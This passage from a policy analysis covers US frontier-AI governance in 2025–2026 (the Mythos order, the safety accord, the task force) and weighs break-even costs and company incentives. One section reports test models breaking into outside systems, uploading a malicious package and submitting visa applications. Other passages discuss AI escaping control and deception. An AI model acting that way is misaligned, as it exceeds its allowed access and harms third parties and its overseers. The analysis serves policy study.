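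Sudden harm looks like the best predictor of approval. It was at least partly present in eight of the ten approvals and one of the three refusals. But if harm made no difference and the three refusals were a random draw from the thirteen cases, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in five. Counting "partly" as "no" gives almost the same odds. The evidence is weaker still because four of the approvals were selected for having followed a disaster or a run of deaths.

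Many of the entries are also matters of judgement, and the cases overlap. Both environmental refusals, for example, concerned coal, so the table cannot separate the effect of lacking company support from the effect of facing the coal industry in particular. The coal industry did lose on the 1990 law, but that was its only defeat, and it came after both the president and the Senate's leader had changed.

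## The Trump administration and frontier AI, 2025–2026

The change of president in 2025 initially removed a rule on AI, whereas an earlier change had helped bring about the acid-rain law of 1990. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked the order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers of the largest models tell the government about their training runs and hand over the results of safety tests. The requirement was modest, and the Commerce Department had not finished its rule on regular reports. But the requirement was binding, because the Act carries penalties for companies that refuse.

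Three days later Trump ordered officials to end whatever else the Biden administration had done to regulate advanced models. A White House plan in July 2025 treated AI as a race, mainly with China. According to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), officials believed that leaving companies alone was the best way to win it. The Commerce Department kept one part of Biden's system, the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center went on testing models that companies volunteered.

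In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for proposals for a national law to displace them. The White House published its proposals on 20 March 2026. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) points out that five of the seven parts asked Congress for new federal action, on subjects such as child safety and fraud. But the White House wanted to stop states from regulating the training of frontier models without creating a federal regulator for it. Carmakers in the 1960s got pre-emption in exchange for a national standard, whereas AI developers would have got it without one. The proposals were not binding, and in July AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still classed them as not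 enacted.

Anthropic was the first AI developer that the Trump administration punished, and the dispute was over limits the company set on its own product. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or to run autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. A federal judge concluded that this was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

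### Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms.

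Mythos had harmed nobody, but Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes a sudden discovery that harm is possible. The warning came from the model's own developer, but it became harder to dismiss as advertising when OpenAI soon gave selected users a model with similar abilities.

The argument inside the administration lasted about six weeks. Kevin Hassett, who directed the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Officials also considered making companies show the government their models before release. Other White House officials and the industry objected to both ideas, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the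 White House chief of staff, worked behind the scenes for some oversight. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, feared that rules would slow the companies. Outside the government, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon urged him to vet the models.

By May officials had a draft order that made early access voluntary, so the supporters of licensing had already lost. Trump still cancelled the signing planned for 21 May, saying he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before a developer shared it with other partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed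 30 days, and Sacks then dropped his opposition.

Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text otherwise nearly identical to the leaked draft. Companies could refuse the review, but they may have fought over its length because a developer that refused might expect trouble from the same government that had blacklisted Anthropic. The Brennan Center thinks companies are well aware of the legal and financial risks. A voluntary 90-day review could then have worked much like a compulsory delay.

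Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is the text of the order, a developer that takes part goes through these steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
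3. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that the operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that its developer could not control, would not qualify on those grounds.

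Under one clause, the section on model access cannot be read to authorize compulsory licensing or pre-clearance. The clause limits only that section, so it does not stop an agency from using powers it has under other laws.

Officials had not settled what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the tests were finished, or if the testers found a danger and the developer disagreed. They also had few people to do the work. *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026), from the German Marshall Fund think tank, counts 20 to 30 full-time staff at CAISI and reports that the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had shrunk from 3,400 employees to 2,200. The White House finished the detailed testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

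### The memorandum and the export directive

On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, treats it as the second sign of a more cautious policy, because it requires rigorous testing and forbids unauthorised surveillance. But Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first, and *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of offering only lip service to civil liberties.

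The text supports the second reading better. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to adoption and get the newest models from several suppliers. He also cancelled Biden's 2024 memorandum and its guidance, which had listed forbidden uses of AI. The new memorandum orders agencies to write standard testing methods within 120 days. Klare also counts a contract clause among the restraints, but that clause restrains suppliers. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Anthropic's refusal in February is the obvious precedent for such conduct. The memorandum binds agencies directly, and companies only if they want government business.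 It gives officials no say over what a developer may build or sell to others.

A week later, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department took a much stronger step. Its export-control office told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had opened to the public. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned officials of a loophole in the safeguards that might let foreign adversaries use the models to find software flaws. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even within the United States, so the office could restrict who used the models.

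The directive was binding, and it took effect before the government had set up the tests that Trump had ordered ten days earlier. Some observers suspected that the company's quarrel with the Pentagon had influenced the decision, which the administration's allies denied. The administration had just ruled out licensing in its order, but it now controlled who could use a particular model. Officials could act quickly because they already had the legal power, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX in 2019.

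### Models that left their tests

Over the following months, AI companies disclosed incidents in which models had done damage without instructions to do so. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models access to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In a September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did. Meta and OpenAI disclosed test incidents of their own, and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

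Attribution was easy in these cases because the companies admitted responsibility, whereas problems with attribution had delayed or confused the response to many other accidents. But the harm was small, and no sympathetic victims came forward. On 14 September, five days after Anthropic's fourth disclosure, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

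Fifteen days later he brought the industry's leaders to the White House to sign an accord on safety. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems
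- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

These resemble the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules for company accounts, but they lack two important parts of that law, the public board that supervises auditors and the prison terms for executives who certify something false.

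Officials thought existing law would partly fill this gap. Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office, was among those who told Curi that outside audits and reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law. Their reasoning is presumably that once directors have a report of a dangerous fault, the company can't safely tell investors that all is well. Securities law protects investors better than it protects anyone else, because a company must disclose what might affect its value, and some dangerous faults might cost it little. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public when they signed, so neither owed the regular disclosures that listed companies do.

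Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The companies accepted that governments might eventually write the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted frontier development to slow down, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility thanks to Trump. On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. The order did not change what developers may do.

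Trump's "hoax" remark can be reconciled with the accord. He was rejecting the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, while the accord covers hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems they should not. In June he had signed a narrower order that dealt only with hacking. Both times he acted on dangers that resembled ordinary security problems.

### The task force and the talks with China

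On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, who had been wary of regulation in the spring. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance are members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), so the task force includes both sides of the argument over the June order. It has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

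On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

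The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Its charter gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) describes two early decisions. Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and other failures, and the president's science advisers will write a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of the models. The members did not discuss new laws or rules. Kupor told Curi that a fixed set of rules would soon be out of date, although he thought different agencies might end up sharing the work of regulation.

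A reporting system could matter more than the accord because it would inform officials as well as company boards. Biden's repealed order also required companies to inform the government, but under threat of penalties. Michael's system has no penalties so far, so a company that delays a report risks little beyond angering officials.

Trump handled AI talks with China separately. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military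 decisions made with AI. Voice of America could not find that agreement in any written statement.

None of this resembles the 1987 missile treaty, which had a text, a list of weapons and inspectors. Neither government has said how it would check whether the other kept its promise, and software is much easier to hide than a missile. The incident channel is the most practical part, since each side could use it without trusting the other much.

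On 19 November Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Bloomberg quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", and Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also has "robust". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "any form of globalist regulation". "Globalist" would mean he was rejecting international rules, which would leave room for American ones, while "robust" would mean he was rejecting strict rules altogether. The Hürriyet Daily News quotation continues "or anything to control and stifle SI", which suggests that he had more than international rules in mind. At the same meeting Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, according to Euronews'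 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Days earlier, the United States had moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. Like the June directive against Anthropic, this restriction had legal force, and its purpose was to keep the technology from foreigners.

### Caution, continuity or both

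Most published judgements of the administration's change of course were written around the time of the June order, so they leave out the accord and the task force. The table extends the record to November.

| Date | Measure | What preceded it | Whom it legally binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Repeal of Biden's order | Change of president | Federal agencies, which had to undo existing measures |
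| March 2026 | Proposals for a national AI law | State AI laws | Nobody unless Congress acts |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on early access to models | Mythos | Federal agencies; developers may decline |
| 5 June 2026 | National security memorandum | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | Federal agencies, and suppliers through their contracts |
| 12 June 2026 | Export directive | A reported loophole in Anthropic's safeguards | Anthropic |
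| 29 September 2026 | Accord with six companies | Models' break-ins during tests | Nobody |
| 15 October 2026 | Task force charter | The accord and further incidents | Nobody outside the government |
| November 2026 | Understandings with Xi | The September summit | Nobody; no agreed text is public |

Klare sees a real shift from giving companies a free hand to a more "custodial" stance. Nitansha Bansal, one of ten Atlantic Council specialists who commented in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues), called the June order a landmark and wondered whether it would grow into a system of regulation. The best evidence for this reading is that officials acted soon after Mythos and again after the break-ins. The memorandum fits it least well, since it mainly speeds up military use.

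CSIS finds that the order mostly extended existing practice to more agencies, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. If so, it is hard to name anything a developer did differently because of the order. CSIS was writing in June, but events in the autumn support its view. The break-ins caused actual harm, whereas the harm from Mythos had been only a possibility, yet the administration responded without giving the government any new power to inspect or stop a model.

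The German Marshall Fund takes a middle position. It calls the June order a small but meaningful shift because the White House now accepts that government has a role in making AI secure. It attributes the shift to Mythos and the approaching midterm elections. By October the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under the order, according to Curi. The companies could have refused, but the reviews still give the Fund's reading some support.

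Trump's change still counts as a reversal, but only narrowly, because the June order lets officials inspect a model only with the developer's consent. The accord does not by itself count towards the reversal, because the auditors and directors who inspect the models are private. The export directive is the only measure that bound a developer, but it fits the definition awkwardly because Commerce officials issued it under an old law, it concerned foreign users, and it is unclear whether Trump intended it as a change in AI policy.

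Trump's own statements suggest that he was pressured more than persuaded. He postponed the order because it might slow American companies, signed it after its main requirement had shrunk by two-thirds, and dismissed the gravest fears about AI three months later. Wiles and Bessent may well have been persuaded. But the supporters of oversight in Trump's administration got the mildest option that still let officials see a model, whereas Shultz probably got Reagan to choose the strictest option on CFCs.

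The task force's recommendations will give better evidence. The June order will look like a first step if the task force proposes making the audits or the incident reports compulsory, but CSIS will have been right if the 120 days end with another voluntary pact.

### Rishi Sunak in 2023

Rishi Sunak, Britain's Conservative prime minister, had made a similar move three years earlier without an accident to prompt him. He had campaigned for his party's leadership in 2022 with a video of European Union rules going into a shredder. In March 2023 his government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, that proposed no new regulator or law. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, such as safety and fairness, but would have no legal duty to do so.

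Sunak's emphasis changed within weeks. ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation, and several prominent researchers were warning publicly of disaster. In April the government set up a £100 million taskforce on the most capable models. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". In June he announced an international summit on AI safety, which suited his open ambition to make Britain the home of global AI safety regulation.

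The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. All of this was voluntary. A week before the summit, Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

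Despite the promise of early testing, Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute access to their models before release. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release. The government conceded in February 2024 that the makers of the most capable systems would eventually need binding rules, but it introduced none before Sunak lost the election in July. The Labour government that followed had promised such rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

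Labour kept the institute after the prime minister who founded it left office. It renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its work towards crime and national security, and the institute was still testing models in 2026. The United States had announced its own institute at the Bletchley summit, which later became CAISI. Trump's officials therefore already had testers inside the Commerce Department when they wanted Mythos and its successors examined.

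## Which mechanisms carry over to advanced AI

Neither Sunak's summit nor Trump's June order followed a disaster, and both relied on the companies' consent. Many people who want binding rules for advanced AI think no government will adopt them until a disaster happens, and some openly hope for a small one.

### Accidents and warning shots

The argument that only a disaster will lead a deregulatory leader to accept AI oversight rests on incentives. The worst dangers of AI are still forecasts, while the companies that would pay for a strict rule can lobby against it all year. A leader who waits loses nothing until voters see the harm, as they did when oil washed onto the beaches at Santa Barbara.

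Others reply that oil spills are the wrong comparison. A president could wait for a blowout before acting because it would not kill the president, but an AI that escaped human control might kill everyone. A leader who believed in that danger would treat it like a possible war. People who make this argument often cite nuclear weapons, which governments feared from the start.

Nuclear history only partly supports these mechanisms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to accept international control before anyone had used the bomb, but the detailed American plans came after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union rejected the main one, the Baruch Plan, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Leaders understood the danger without an accident of their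 own, but they had seen two cities destroyed, and they still did not agree on international control.

The reply also requires the leader to believe in the danger. Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax in September 2026, so for now he does not meet that condition. Bessent and Wiles pressed for oversight before anyone was hurt, but the danger they were responding to was hacking, which officials already understood.

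A worse problem with waiting for an accident is that the first large one could also be the last. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines an existential risk as one from which humanity could never recover, so nobody could learn from it. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any accident people survive will probably involve a weaker system. Companies could then argue for building a smarter one. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a germ weapon, companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

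The supplement compares this with Covid-19. The mere possibility that the virus escaped from a laboratory might have led governments to ban the riskiest virus experiments, but by August 2025 most had not. The supplement also describes the response to earlier signs of AI deception as a collective shrug. That description fits 2026 less well, since Trump obtained a safety accord within weeks of the models' break-ins. But those break-ins were the closest any system had come to acting outside its makers' control, and they led to promises that no law enforces.

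Attribution was easy in the break-ins but would be harder after a germ attack. Investigators would first have to show that someone had made the germ, and then that AI had helped. The developer might have records of the incriminating conversations, but an attacker could spread the questions over several accounts or use a model downloaded to a private computer. Even a fault in a hospital's AI might look at first like a power cut or a bad software update. Small accidents may therefore be the easiest to trace.

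Proposals for overseeing AI are ready, a condition that offshore drilling did not meet in 2010. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, two leading developers have published detailed plans, and members of both parties in the House have drafted a bill. A large accident that everyone blamed on AI would probably bring some binding federal rule. It is much less certain that the rule would address loss of control, since lawmakers would write it to address the accident that had just happened.

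### The break-even probability

Reagan's economists could start from measured links between ultraviolet light and skin cancer, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the probability of the harms feared from AI. The economists' case for the second cut also depended on the discount rate, which matters less for AI because the feared harms may come within a decade or two.

An analyst who can't estimate a probability can still calculate how large it would have to be to justify a rule. If a rule costs *C* a year and would prevent a loss of *L*, it breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by

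*p* = *C* / *L*

The table is an illustration but uses some real figures. IFP, a technology policy think tank, estimates that CAISI, the government's testing centre, has $15 million a year and would need at least $84 million to do the work the White House has assigned to it. The second cost, $10 billion, is an invented figure that allows for companies' spending and delayed products. Each death counts as $10 million, a conventional figure in the United States.

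| Loss the rule would prevent | Rule costs $84 million a year | Rule costs $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of damage | 1 in 12 | Never breaks even |
| 1.3 million American deaths, as in the Covid-19 pandemic ($13 trillion) | 1 in 155,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| The deaths of all 340 million Americans ($3,400 trillion) | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 340,000 |

The first row uses the minimum damage that California's and New York's laws treat as catastrophic. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), both laws also count an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

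Even with break-even probabilities as low as those in the last two rows, officials could disagree about whether a rule is worthwhile. Suppose two officials agree that the $84 million rule would prevent one in ten disasters on the scale of Covid-19. One thinks the yearly chance of such a disaster is 1 in 1,000, so the rule is worth $1.3 billion a year, about 15 times its cost. The other thinks the chance is 1 in a million, so the rule is worth $1.3 million a year and costs about 65 times as much as it saves. Neither has any record of past AI disasters to prove the other wrong.

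*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a way to narrow the gap for deliberate misuse. Analysts would describe possible attacks, estimate the harm without AI, and use indicators such as test scores to estimate how much AI adds. This would at least show officials where they disagree. But someone must still judge how much a higher test score raises the chance of an attack. The proposal also uses a different method for the danger of AI automating AI research.

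Economists have nevertheless tried to put AI risk into money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the same $10 million. A person facing a 1 percent chance of death should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove it, which is more than a year of American output per person. How much a country should actually spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones's basic formula is

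*s* / (1 − *s*) = *e* × *d* × *v*

where *s* is the share of national income to spend, *e* is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more, *d* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1 percent and 180, the answer is about 1.8 percent of national income a year.

The full model assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk. The best share of national income to spend is then 15.8 percent if the risk over the next decade is 1 percent, and 8.3 percent if it is 0.5 percent. Solving the same equation for smaller risks gives zero below about 0.24 percent, so the recommendation depends heavily on the assumed risk. Jones considers 1 percent a reasonable benchmark and cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.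 Such a survey of opinions is much weaker evidence than a medical study of ultraviolet light.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1 percent. In its baseline case, society should develop transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. These results make a strong case for spending more on safety than the world does now, because they hold even at risk estimates that most researchers would call low. They would not persuade an official who thinks the risk is one in a million.

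Cost-benefit analysis may not suit such a risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites McGinnis, who used such analysis to argue that the case against regulating AI for existential risk now is overwhelming. The paper replies that even Sunstein, whose work critics of precaution cite, accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. Regulators would then look for the cheapest effective protection instead of proving that benefits exceed costs. This is close to the insurance reasoning that Shultz attributed to Reagan, and it probably suits AI better than a cost-benefit ratio would.

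Federal officials also judge rules differently than they did in 1987. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) describes a January 2025 order that requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs with savings. Under that test, a rule gets no credit for preventing deaths. In January 2026 the EPA declined to put a dollar value on the health benefits of a rule on gas turbines because it considered the estimates too uncertain. If the administration rejects such estimates for air pollution, which researchers have studied for decades, it is unlikely to accept them for AI. Costs remain easy to present. California commissioned economists to estimate what its rules on risk assessments and automated decisions would cost business, and AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* treats the result as a lower bound for similar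 rules elsewhere.

### What the AI companies want

DuPont endorsed limits on CFCs when it expected binding American rules anyway, wanted its foreign competitors to face the same limits, and had substitutes to sell. The leading AI companies now publicly support stricter oversight than the president does. On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary access, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed mandatory federal testing. Anthropic (2026) published a stricter plan eight days later.

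| Question | DuPont, 1986–1988 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should be compulsory? | A worldwide cap; later it supported an end to CFCs | Federal tests before release, once CAISI can do them | Tests, outside evaluators and reports of serious incidents |
| Could government stop the product? | Yes, by limiting how much companies make | No; the developer decides | Yes, though Anthropic leaves the method open |
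| Which rules should apply? | The same limits for foreign producers | One federal law in place of state laws on frontier safety | State laws stay unless the federal law is at least as strong |

The most important difference between the OpenAI and Anthropic plans is over stopping a release. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could also release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares his company's plan to the FAA's inspection of aircraft before they fly, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's plan would let an agency seek fines, bans on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One option in the plan would require the agency to go to court first.

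OpenAI's reasons for wanting one national law resemble the carmakers' reasons in 1967. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, warns on the company's behalf against a "patchwork" of state laws. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to copy one another's laws, which would create a national standard. This part of the DuPont story carries over best because the threat of differing state laws is real. California's law already has penalties, and companies can escape differing state rules only through Congress or the courts. Trump wants to remove state laws, which gives him a reason to accept a federal one. But if his Justice Department defeated the state laws in court, the companies would have much less reason to support any federal rule.

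The details of such a bargain could leave the public worse off. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that Congress could displace state laws in a day, while CAISI would need years to build the tests. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI's ability to improve itself. In the meantime, nothing would replace the state laws that had been in force. Khan also notes that OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the companies it will test. The audits could keep out new competitors, depending on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. This would protect small firms, but a company that grew past the threshold would face the full cost at once.

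The companies also want permission to cooperate. In its plan, OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can share safety methods and incident reports. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Subscribers had just sued several AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement among competitors. DuPont didn't need a waiver, because the Montreal Protocol bound its competitors by law. A compulsory rule would likewise bind an AI company's competitors, which gives companies that want to slow down a reason to prefer it to an accord.

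Campaign spending makes the companies' support for oversight look weaker. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections), got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and from investors in the company. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that such groups aim to block state rules and punish lawmakers who push them. The rival network, Public First, favours regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group within it in February 2026. DuPont resisted faster CFC cuts even after endorsing a treaty, which suggests caution about companies' public statements too.

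"Safer AI" is a poor match for DuPont's CFC substitutes. A refrigerator maker could see that a new coolant worked, and the law forced it to stop buying the old one. A customer can't easily tell whether one AI model is less likely than another to escape control, and may not pay more for the safer one, since most of the benefit goes to other people. AI companies also hope to sell frontier models for years, whereas CFCs were an ageing product with thin margins.

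A rule could create some of the missing demand. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies refuse to use frontier systems that have not passed a recognised safety evaluation. Like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, this would penalise those who stay outside the system, but only companies that want government business. Developers could also sell models that find and repair software flaws, but that business gives them a reason to build more capable models, which would also have the skills needed for hacking.

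### Fear for markets

George W. Bush could present an accounting law as a way to save the stock market because investors had already begun to leave it, but customers have not left AI. Trump delayed his June order because he feared it would slow American companies, much as officials in 1998 blocked rules on derivatives because they feared driving the business abroad.

An accident could make this fear a reason for oversight. Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, told a House committee in June 2023 that a major accident could cost the United States its lead in AI, as accidents had set back nuclear power. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because American utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island. But a leader who wants the industry to grow can use this argument to support oversight without conceding that growth is a mistake. Bessent, who had to protect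 banks from hackers, may already have reasoned in a similar way about Mythos, but the result was a voluntary scheme.

### Electoral competition

Nixon and Muskie competed to propose stricter pollution rules because voters had come to rank pollution among the country's main problems, and the issue could still win or lose either man the presidency. The public seems to favour rules on AI too. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey the same year, about 80 percent of adults, including large majorities in both parties, wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

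These polls measure opinion but not how much AI matters to a voter choosing between candidates, and a rule that nearly everyone favours can still influence very few votes.

The 2026 midterm elections offer a second kind of evidence, but it is hard to interpret. The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of that, $21.3 million went on Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI law and was running for Congress. He lost in June, but said the spending had drawn attention to AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by October the industry's groups were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Only 5 percent of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

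Most Republicans whom AI super PACs backed then lost in November, including the groups' largest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But a president's party usually loses seats at midterms, so many of these candidates might have lost anyway. Bores's defeat is also weak evidence, since money was spent in support of him too and his opponent was another Democrat. The results do show that industry money doesn't guarantee victory, which may make other politicians less afraid of it.

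Groups on both sides of the argument also spent money on races for state office, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026). State politicians may compete for credit first, which would add to the pressure for a national law.

Trump has less to gain than Nixon had in 1970, because the Constitution bars him from a third term. His position is closer to Nixon's in late 1972, when Nixon vetoed a popular water law without visible political damage. Members of Congress and the 2028 candidates still have votes to win and might compete to propose stricter laws, but neither party yet has a rival whom voters associate with AI as they associated Muskie with pollution. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the House draft, so their parties can share the credit. That makes a moderate law easier to agree on and a strict one less likely, though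 a crowded presidential primary could quickly change that.

### Rivalry and what inspectors could check

Reagan distrusted the Soviet Union, but he signed the missile treaty because inspectors could count missiles and watch their destruction. Hatz found that verification is the problem that comes up most often in scholars' proposals for similar agreements on AI. A finished model is a set of files that someone can copy in secret. Many private companies build AI systems, which may have both civilian and military uses and may change before negotiators finish a text.

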